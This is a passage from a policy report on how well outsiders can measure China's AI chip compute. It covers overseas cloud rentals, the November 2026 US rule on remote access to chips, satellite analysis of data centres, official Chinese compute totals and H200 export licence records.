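ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis offers a more independent check. Its author, who had not seen the first author's numbers, estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e in total. Subtracting the central figures for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which add up to 1.82 million, leaves 980,000 for rented ones, close to the earlier figure of 1.026 million. But the author calls the demand estimate the less precise of the two, and a small percentage error in the total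 becomes a large one in the remainder. If demand were 20 per cent lower, the remainder would be 420,000, and if it were 20 per cent higher, 1.54 million.

### Did the controls send this demand abroad?

Companies also rent chips for reasons unrelated to export controls. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud providers, though both are allowed to buy Nvidia chips. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of TikTok users outside China and would want servers near them even without the controls.

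The timing nonetheless suggests that the controls had a large effect. Sources told reporters of a steady shift to leased clusters abroad after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to TechSpot. The manager of a Singaporean data centre called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware legally. Chinese firms still have an incentive to rent. King notes that US licences reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, while a firm that rents could use as many of the faster Blackwell chips as it can pay for.

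Without the controls, many Chinese developers would still have rented chips, but more often from Alibaba or Tencent, in data centres inside China. Nvidia would have recorded those chips as sales to Chinese companies, and analysts could have added them to China's total without knowing who rented them. Because of the controls, both the chips and the cloud providers renting them out are abroad, which is why this compute is so hard to attribute.

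BIS guidance from May 2026 may have encouraged the same move. After Washington said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion framework, Chinese companies had an opportunity to buy chips for their subsidiaries abroad, and some did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department then announced it would enforce licence requirements for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

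The guidance restricted buying chips but not renting them. If a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance buys a chip, the sale should now appear as Chinese revenue in Nvidia's accounts, where customers are classified by headquarters. If ByteDance instead rents the same chip from Aolani, the chip presumably isn't counted as Chinese revenue. Any firm that switched from buying to renting because of the guidance therefore made its chip use harder to track, at least for public analysts.

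### Earlier attempts to open the records

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud services. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. These checks would have given the US government much of the information that ChinaTalk had to guess. They would not have covered a company like Aolani unless it was reselling an American provider's service. In April 2026 ChinaTalk was still asking the department to put the proposal into effect.

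The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let BIS regulate chip rentals as it regulates shipments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, BIS could then write rules requiring providers to check that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, and could seek civil or criminal penalties against companies in the United States or abroad that did not comply. Passing the bill would not by itself identify any customers, because BIS would first have to write the rules. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter, expected the Senate to pass the bill too.

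### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule does not rely on the bill, because it still regulates chips rather than cloud services. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

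Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case. US export law generally treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement just by not asking about the data centre's customers.

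"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, the adjusted speed that BIS also uses to set its limits for single chips. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) implies the same figure when it equates 790 million TPP with 50,000 H100s. The threshold is therefore:

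12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is equivalent to 95 servers of eight chips each, or only about 300 chips if they are B200s. Tencent's contract in Japan is nearly 50 times the limit. Scher and Thiergart warned that a developer could spread one large training run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which is also well above the limit.

An operator can't always stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule counts chips in "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Osaka would therefore exceed the limit only if the two sites work as one system.

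The rule also applies to chips exported long ago. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later begins to rent a Chinese firm computing power equivalent to more than 760 H100s, it needs a licence for the change, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers at that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

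A separate part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. Oracle can therefore still receive chips in Johor without this licence, but the other part of the rule applies if it rents them to ByteDance. Aolani would presumably need a licence for every new shipment.

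BIS made one exception, requiring no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. This could matter a great deal because ByteDance, which may well be the largest Chinese renter of chips abroad, runs one of the biggest recommender systems in the world. The same Nvidia chips can rank videos and train a language model at different times, and a provider that meters only chip-hours could not tell which they were doing.

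### What Washington might learn from it

At best, the rule will produce a register of Chinese tenants. To get a licence by February, a provider presumably has to say who its customer is, where the chips are and how many it is renting out. If most large providers applied, BIS would have a nearly complete list of the biggest rentals. The rule also requires data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership, so even providers that never apply should have better records for an investigator to demand.

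The US government seems to lack this information. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that BIS did not say how much computing was at issue when it announced the rule. BIS may have an estimate that it prefers to keep secret, but the announcement would have been a natural time to give one, since the rule was meant to close a loophole.

BIS will probably learn less from the monthly reports than from the licences. The reports cover shipments to American companies in five countries, so BIS should be able to see how many chips Oracle has in Malaysia. If the reports record only the recipient, BIS won't be able to see how many of those chips ByteDance is using.

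Instead of applying, a provider can also end a Chinese tenant's contract, in which case BIS learns only that the tenant has gone, or it can keep each tenant under the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so may be sensible compliance and could make Chinese use easier to audit, but it could also keep sites from counting as linked.

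Chinese firms could hide a small laboratory's chips by splitting them across sites, but not the present total of 1.026 million H100e. To stay below the threshold, at 760 H100e per site, they would need about 1,350 separate data centres with no links between them. Few customers training a large model would accept unlinked sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

Intermediaries are a more serious problem. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a start-up with Chinese founders and a genuine head office in Singapore may fall outside it. A Chinese firm could also rent through a chain of resellers, each of which knows only the next. Due diligence on ownership should catch crude versions of this but will catch fewer careful ones. The neoclouds, about which ChinaTalk knew least, are also the least likely to have a large compliance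 department.

The deadline gives some providers more reason to cooperate than others. Oracle has to buy new Nvidia chips every year, so the threat of future restrictions is severe. A small company that already has all the chips it expects to need might risk them by not cooperating. Some providers may also be afraid to apply for permission to continue renting to Chinese firms, because they would have to admit to the existing rentals. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of those earlier rentals.

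Chinese customers could also move to data centres in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage this, and BIS describes its rule as covering exports to overseas data centres. A chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so renting it to a Chinese firm seems to remain legal. Such a move would improve US visibility, though it would look like a failure of the policy. The operator, the chips and the billing records would be within reach of an American subpoena, even if no rule required anyone to report them.

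Tang and Tran thought Chinese firms might return to smuggling. That would be the worst outcome for visibility, because smuggled chips are even harder to count than rented ones. Moving to Huawei's chips would reduce visibility less, but Huawei is short of memory and could not quickly replace a million H100e. The rule may therefore reduce Chinese firms' compute while making what remains harder to measure.

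Nobody can yet say which of these effects will be largest. The early reactions are mostly political. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule. If Beijing told its companies not to disclose their ownership to foreign providers, for instance, the due diligence would become much harder.

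By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the definition of linked sites. If BIS publishes the number of data centres that apply for a licence by 17 February, that number would be the first measurement of the rule's effect.

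## What can outsiders still see of China's data centres?

Outsiders depend on owners' announcements, satellite images and Chinese government publications to learn about data centres in China. Some owners have announced less since the US began to sanction them. The clearest case involves supercomputers built for science and defence, and it began before the AI chip controls.

### Why China stopped entering the Top500

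The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Operators enter voluntarily by running a standard calculation called Linpack and sending in the result, as the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* explains. Chinese machines first led the list in 2010 and still led it in 2017.

In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to the Entity List. The notice on GovInfo described them and a military university as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which can do at least a billion billion calculations per second (one exaflop). One stated reason was that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and customers for its machines, so other supercomputer owners could reasonably conclude that publicity was risky. In April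 2021 *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven more organisations, including the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

By then, a Chinese machine had reportedly reached exascale. According to an anonymous source in *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, Sunway OceanLight sustained 1.05 exaflops on Linpack in March 2021, more than twice the speed of the top-ranked machine at the time. OceanLight did not appear on the next list, which came out in June, two months after the new sanctions.

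Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting altogether. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 2022 and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, which is probably too early. Most likely, China stopped submitting its biggest machines first and ordinary ones later.

The evidence on why Chinese owners keep their machines off the Top500 is second-hand but consistent. South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reports that a Chinese scientist involved in the work, who was not authorised to speak to the press, blamed worsening relations with the United States. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports that Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, speculated that if China had the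 world's fastest computer, Washington might restrict more technology. insideHPC calls fear of further sanctions the consensus theory. China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers also leaves out the exascale machines, so their owners have been keeping them out of domestic as well as foreign rankings.

This episode shows that Chinese owners stop publicising their systems when publicity seems to bring sanctions, but it doesn't show that the AI chip controls reduced visibility. Both rounds of listings, and OceanLight's absence, came more than a year before those controls began in October 2022. The Entity List also works differently, naming particular organisations, in these cases mainly for military links, while the chip controls restrict a type of product for a whole country.

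The loss of Chinese entries matters less for AI because the Top500 is a poor measure of AI compute. Its benchmark, Linpack, uses 64-bit numbers, which suit physics simulations, while AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Reuters notes that Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies mostly don't enter their AI machines either, so even with full Chinese participation the list would have missed most of the world's AI compute.

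LineShine, a Chinese machine that did enter, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. It is at the Shenzhen centre that BIS had listed five years earlier, and it uses Chinese-designed general-purpose processors and no AI chips. On a test closer to AI work it reached 7.92 exaflops and came fourth, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). An H100 can do about one petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop) on 16-bit numbers, so roughly 8,000 H100s at full rated speed would match that result. China probably has many AI data centres with more computing power than that.

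Experts told Reuters that China wanted recognition for its chip designers. Entering the list also carried little risk for the centre, which was already on the Entity List and had built the machine around Chinese processors. The secrecy doesn't seem to have ended, because the November 2026 list included no other big new system from China (TOP500, 2026).

### Have outsiders lost track of AI data centres?

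*Trends in AI Supercomputers* provides the most direct test of whether secrecy has hidden AI data centres. It compared its dataset with IDC's national total for China and found no decline in coverage after the controls. The table gives the 16-bit figures behind that comparison. The last column adds a stricter measure, the dataset's growth during the year as a share of the growth in IDC's total.

| End of year | Dataset (exaflops) | IDC total (exaflops) | Share of total | Share of the year's growth |
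| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% | |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% | 10% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% | 34% |

The share of growth that the researchers detected varies much more than the share of the total. In 2023, the first full year of the chip controls, they detected a twentieth of China's new performance. In 2024 they detected a third. Owners may have disclosed less for a year and then more, but a few large systems with start dates in the wrong year could produce the same pattern. The number of new Chinese systems dipped earlier, in 2021 and 2022. If secrecy were the main cause, the two measures would probably have dipped together.

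IDC's total may also miss hidden chips. For coverage at the end of 2024 to be no better than the previous year's 10 per cent, China's true total would have to be at least 1,460 exaflops, twice IDC's figure. IDC would have to have missed the equivalent of about 735,000 H100s. Epoch AI's highest plausible figure for chips smuggled in 2024 is equivalent to 419,000 H100s, so smuggling alone is unlikely to be hiding a fall in coverage.

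Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Two Chinese-language analysts searched specifically for systems in China and Hong Kong, and a member of Epoch AI's staff checked most of the Chinese entries a second time. Secrecy may therefore have increased the work needed to achieve the same coverage. The test also compares one year with another, and does not measure how much Chinese owners would have published without the controls.

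It also measures only how much of China's performance the researchers found, not how well they understood it. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, or give a speed without saying which number format it applies to. Some combine several sites, and others count server racks, which analysts can't easily convert to chips. The dataset identifies only about 2,000 of the 200,000 or more A800s and H800s that Chinese firms bought. A researcher may know that a data centre exists and how fast it is supposed to be, but not whether it contains Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or both.

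Coverage of American systems is about as poor, at an estimated 10 to 20 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the researchers found no reliable national total for the United States and relied instead on chip production and on what individual companies reportedly own. Still, it suggests that ordinary commercial secrecy explains most of what outsiders can't see in China.

The researchers also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems and anonymised the systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been censored or replaced with malware. Public research can therefore destroy the evidence it relies on. It is unclear how much of this interference is a reaction to export controls, since Beijing has other reasons to dislike foreign analysts reading Chinese websites. Other researchers can ask for access to the withheld information, but readers without it have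 to take the Chinese part of the data largely on trust.

### From cooling towers to chips

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on company statements, because they don't depend on what owners choose to disclose. The images show buildings, substations, backup generators and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is the most useful of these, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the data centre has to remove.

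The best worked example is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, bought high-resolution images and counted the cooling units on each building. In outline, the calculation goes:

power for computing = heat the cooling units can remove × share of server racks in use

H100e = power for computing ÷ power per chip × speed of the chip relative to an H100

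The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts. About 76 per cent of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use, which reduces the estimate to 216 megawatts.

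They then had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades are turning, because the satellite records each colour at a different moment. Cars outside one building were another clue. Three of the four buildings showed such signs, and together they use an estimated 170 megawatts.

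The last step relies on other evidence, because satellite images don't show what is inside the racks. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with whatever chips it had been selling four months earlier. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper limit is about four times the lower one, so this estimate of a single known site is far less precise than ChinaTalk's figure for all of China's legal purchases.

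The interval is so wide because changing a single assumption can move the estimate a long way. If every rack were in use, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e, and if only half were, it would fall to 53,000. The type of chip matters as much, since the same power could run about 121,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. H100s aren't a serious possibility at a flagship site for Huawei's own chips, but they would be at a data centre whose owner might have bought smuggled ones.

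The estimate also can't be used to check Huawei's production independently, because its chip mix comes from an estimate of Huawei's sales. Cottier and Bye found that Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of the 910Cs sold by March 2026 and took this as a sign that the figure was plausible. The figure would have looked just as plausible if the sales estimate had been a third too high. Images can, however, set a minimum for production. If analysts found running data centres with room for more chips than Huawei is thought to have made, and could rule out other chips, they would know that the sales estimate was too low.

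Satellite images are particularly good at revealing future capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching had about 20 months' notice. A further building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e. The exact dates are less reliable than the sequence, because Epoch AI has only seven high-resolution images of the site and its timeline has no observation between June 2025 and March 2026. Satellite analysis is also easier when Chinese officials keep publishing information. For the fourth building, Epoch AI relied partly on a local government announcement that an official filing was complete.

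### What satellites miss

Satellites are best at finding very large sites, which probably hold less than half of China's compute. In a broad search of Chinese data centres, Cottier and Bye identified only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If all three are about the same size, they together hold roughly 240,000 H100e, or 13 per cent of the 1.82 million inside China under ChinaTalk's central estimates.

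The rest is spread across many sites. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, and identifies more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity. If the two figures cover the same sites, the average site has about 3 exaflops, equivalent to 3,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A site that size needs only four or five megawatts, so it would fit easily into part of an ordinary data centre, where its cooling would be hard to tell apart from that of the web servers.

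Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips or whether the chips are training a model or running one. A cloud company's building may serve a hundred customers, and its cooling fans would look the same whichever customer was using the most power. Images can't reveal chips in storage either. They can show foreign data centres, but not the chips that Chinese firms rent in them.

The chip controls have probably made China's compute slightly easier to see from above. At Horinger, Huawei's chips use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, 50% more than an H100 needs. Chinese firms that have to buy Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's therefore need more power and cooling for the same compute. This is one of the few ways the move to domestic chips leaves more evidence, and it doesn't make up for the loss of sales records.

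### How far can the official totals be trusted?

The Chinese government regularly publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute. The National Data Administration put it at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reported 1,882 exaflops. MIIT's figure for the end of June was 2,185 exaflops, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026).

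These figures mean little without the number format, because a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones. Dividing a figure by an H100's 8-bit speed gives a very different result from dividing it by the chip's 16-bit speed.

| If the total counts | Speed of one H100 | 1,590 exaflops equals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit calculations | About 2 petaflops | 800,000 H100e |
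| 16-bit calculations | About 1 petaflop | 1.6 million H100e |
| Ordinary 32-bit calculations | About 0.067 petaflops | 24 million H100e |

The 32-bit result is impossible, since it exceeds the roughly 20 million H100e that American designers sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Choosing between the other two is harder because chipmakers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation and is typically twice the normal speed. If data centres reported sparse 16-bit speeds, the total would again be only 800,000 H100e.

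The official totals probably refer to ordinary 16-bit speeds. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops and specifies 16-bit numbers. MIIT's figure for June 2026 is 177 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 789 exaflops in June 2025, so the two figures almost certainly belong to the same series. At 16 bits, the April 2026 total converts to 1.88 million H100e, close to the 1.82 million total from ChinaTalk's estimates for chips in China. At 8 bits, it would convert to about 940,000, which is below the sum of ChinaTalk's lower limits.

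The close match may be partly luck, because the two totals probably don't count the same things. A national total for AI computing may well include older and weaker cards that ChinaTalk ignored. It may also leave out smuggled chips, because owners who fear American attention have little reason to report them to a ministry that publishes statistics.

The growth of the official total is another reason for caution. Between June 2025 and June 2026 it rose by almost 1,400 exaflops, or 1.4 million H100e at 16 bits. If Huawei's output was spread evenly over each year and smuggling continued at the rate in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, Huawei and smuggled chips together would have added about 1.2 million. Smaller Chinese chipmakers could have supplied most of the rest, but only if the government counted nearly every smuggled chip. Otherwise the total must include something else, such as weaker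 cards or capacity that is not yet running.

IDC's figures also grew more slowly than the government's. Tao reports that IDC expected 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025, about a third less than the government later announced, and 2,782 by 2028. The official figure had already passed 2,450 by the end of July 2026, according to ServerNews. China's reported results are also hard to reconcile with its targets. Strider and SCSP put the national goal for 2025 at 105 exaflops of AI compute, and the reported result was 15 times that. Either construction far exceeded planners' expectations, or the government now counts more kinds of equipment than the target covered.

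China's official totals for computing power have long been estimates rather than counts of machines. The 2021 *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, written by a state think tank and available in English from CSET, put the country's total at 135 exaflops. It estimated the general-purpose part from servers alone and left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. These choices are defensible, but foreign analysts need to know about them before using the total. Officials who want to show progress also have an incentive to choose methods that produce a higher figure.

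Outside analysts can best use the official total as a rough check on estimates built from chip sales. A figure of 1.6 million H100e makes it hard to argue that China has only a few hundred thousand, or that it secretly has ten million. The total doesn't show who owns the chips and gives very little indication of where they are. The same National Data Administration report counted 42 large AI clusters but didn't give their names or sizes, so analysts can't use the count to decide where to look with satellites.

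Some coverage has treated the official total as evidence of hidden compute, even though the Chinese government had just published it. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, compares MIIT's 1,882 exaflops with the Chinese machines on the Top500. As the article acknowledges, converting the total to the Top500's more demanding standard reduces it to between 120 and 230 exaflops, so number formats alone account for a factor of 8 to 16. Most of the remaining gap consists of company data centres of a kind that American firms don't submit to the Top500 either.

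Washington has no comparable tally of American compute. Private companies own most of it and measure it in different ways, according to The Star, which cites estimates of the US share of world capacity ranging from 50 to 75 per cent. Comparing the two countries therefore requires outside estimates for both, and these agree fairly well on the United States but less well on China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which counts known systems, gives the United States about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China made itself.

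## What does licensing tell Washington about Chinese buyers?

Satellite images and official totals reveal little about who owns or uses China's AI chips. An exporter that needs a licence has to tell the US government who will own and use the chips before shipping them, which is the best reason to think that controls improve visibility. When the A100 was uncontrolled, Nvidia did not have to tell Washington which Chinese company would use the chips or which others might rent time on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposed extending licensing to every high-end chip.

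How much Washington learns this way depends on what exporters have to disclose and whether anyone checks it.

### Export records that exist without a licence

Ordinary exports leave some record too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the exporter or its freight company has to file the shipment's details electronically before goods leave the United States. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read these filings, but the public can't. So it is a slight exaggeration to say that nobody in an open market has to tell the government who receives a chip.

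Washington learns only a little about Chinese buyers from export filings, because they cover goods that leave the United States, and Nvidia's chips mostly come from factories in Taiwan. A chip that went straight from Taiwan to a server maker in China would not have needed a filing. The recipient may also be a middleman. Avellar and Grunewald describe a sales network with a few big distributors and many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is liable for a reseller's actions only if it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips, although BIS expects sellers to follow up on suspicious signs and not to avoid learning about them.

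### Advance notice and inventory logs

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception to its licence requirement, called Notified Advanced Computing, for certain chips just under the main limit (BIS 2023). An exporter that wants to ship one to China notifies BIS 25 days ahead, and BIS either allows the shipment or requires a licence application. In principle, this lets the government monitor sales without stopping them.

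The exception did not cover the most important product, Nvidia's H20. For a chip with the H20's performance per unit of area, the exception applied only from a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is about 2,370. Nvidia could therefore sell nearly 1.5 million H20s to China without a licence and without notifying BIS, until BIS imposed a licence requirement in April 2025.

BIS gets more detailed information from foreign data centres that it approves in advance. These can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but they have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. The logs show which chips are on site now, rather than only what someone was licensed to ship. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules don't require such logs, and they suggest that BIS extend the requirement to other buyers. The programme is meant for data centres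 in third countries, so at best it gives BIS information about the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### What an H200 application has to contain

The H200 rule of January 2026 requires exporters to disclose far more about chips that go to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists nine certifications an exporter must make to get case-by-case review. Without them, BIS presumes it will deny the license. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table shows the requirements that matter most for visibility.

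| What the exporter provides | What BIS can learn | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of the same chips shipped to US customers | The most that China may buy | Who the Chinese buyers are |
| Test results from an independent US laboratory | The chip's true speed and memory | Where the chip goes afterwards |
| The buyer's KYC procedures and physical security | How the buyer says it will screen users | Whether it does |
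| A list of intended remote users | Which firms plan to rent the chips | Users who sign up later or hide behind another company |
| Confirmation that the chips are not for military use | A statement that investigators can hold against the exporter | What the chips actually do |

The list of remote users is the most valuable item. It must include any intended cloud customer located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If Alibaba bought H200s for its cloud business, BIS would learn the names of intended customers, which no satellite image or sales record could reveal. The buyer must also promise not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of models trained on the chips with anyone the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.

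The exporter draws up the customer list when it applies for a licence, but a large cloud company gains and loses customers every day. The published rule does not require updates, though individual licences may carry further conditions. The information also comes from the Chinese buyer, through an exporter that wants to make the sale.

The laboratory test provides no information about the buyer, and it only has to cover a representative sample of each batch. But the chips must come to the United States for testing, and BIS still refuses by default to license shipments from anywhere else. Every legally exported H200 should therefore appear in a US export filing, unlike the H20s shipped directly from Taiwan.

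### Setting a cap without knowing the total

The rule also limits how many chips China can buy:

most that China may buy = 50% × number of the same chips shipped to US customers for use in the United States

To apply the cap, BIS has to know how many H200s Nvidia has sold in the United States. Nvidia does not publish that number, but a license applicant has to give BIS the exact figure. Outsiders have to estimate it. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, thought the cap could allow as many as 2 million H200s, while Tang and Tran, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, cited an estimate of just under a million. These figures imply American sales of about 4 million and 2 million, which differ by a factor of two.

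The cap does not depend on how much compute China already has. Phillips-Robins and Tan would prefer a limit that does, so that total US compute stays about 8 or 9 times China's. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, has proposed a minimum of 10 to 1. They put the current ratio somewhere between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, which is too wide a range for Moolenaar's rule to work well. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e. A 10-to-1 rule would allow China 2 million:

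- If the current ratio is 12 to 1, China has 1.67 million H100e and could buy about 330,000 more.
- If the current ratio is 9 to 1, China has 2.22 million and could buy none.

Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge this difficulty and say the government would have to decide which mistake it would rather make, selling too many chips or blocking harmless sales. The government can't settle the question from licence records, because they cover only one of the four channels through which China gets compute.

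### What the first applications revealed

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee made a rare public release of BIS records on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). According to a BIS summary dated 11 May, companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips since December 2025, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications (J News Network, *House panel releases records*, 2026).

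| Buyer | Chips approved |
| --- | --- |
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | About 608,000 |

These records link specific buyers to specific quantities, which Nvidia's accounts never do. They also show how Washington applied its own limits. US licences reportedly allow each customer 75,000 H200s, and Tencent's total is exactly twice that, so BIS may have treated a Tencent subsidiary as a separate customer.

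The applications are less useful as a measure of demand. At one H100e per chip, the 3.4 million chips would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese firms have, including what they rent abroad. Some of that demand is probably real, but companies that expect BIS to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more than they need. In one application, Nvidia asked to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, almost three times as many as BIS approved for Tencent in total. Several suppliers could also have applied to sell to the same customer.

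Approvals are a poor measure of what China received. The documents mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. If China had received between 50,000 and 100,000 H200s by the autumn, as Nvidia's revenue suggests, that was only 6 to 11 per cent of the approved total.

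BIS can avoid that mistake by comparing licences with export filings. The same filings should show whether the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong were there, if the chips left the United States legally. Public analysts have no way to check. Licensing has therefore improved the government's view of legal purchases much more than the public's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2023 that the law requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless it decides that release would serve the national interest, with limited exceptions for requests from congressional committees. When ChinaTalk and Epoch AI published their estimates in April 2026, BIS was already approving sales to named buyers. The details became public seven months later, and only because Brian Mast, a committee chairman, used his own authority to release them. He called the release the most detailed disclosure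 in the history of the 2018 export control law.

### An empty office in Beijing

In its January rule, BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. At least one approval suggests that it did not check carefully. Earlier in 2026, it cleared New Matrix, a Chinese company, to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi, Trump yönetiminden vizeyi alan Çinli şirketlerin* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish edition of a New York Times investigation, describes the company's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, as a bare grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should have been.

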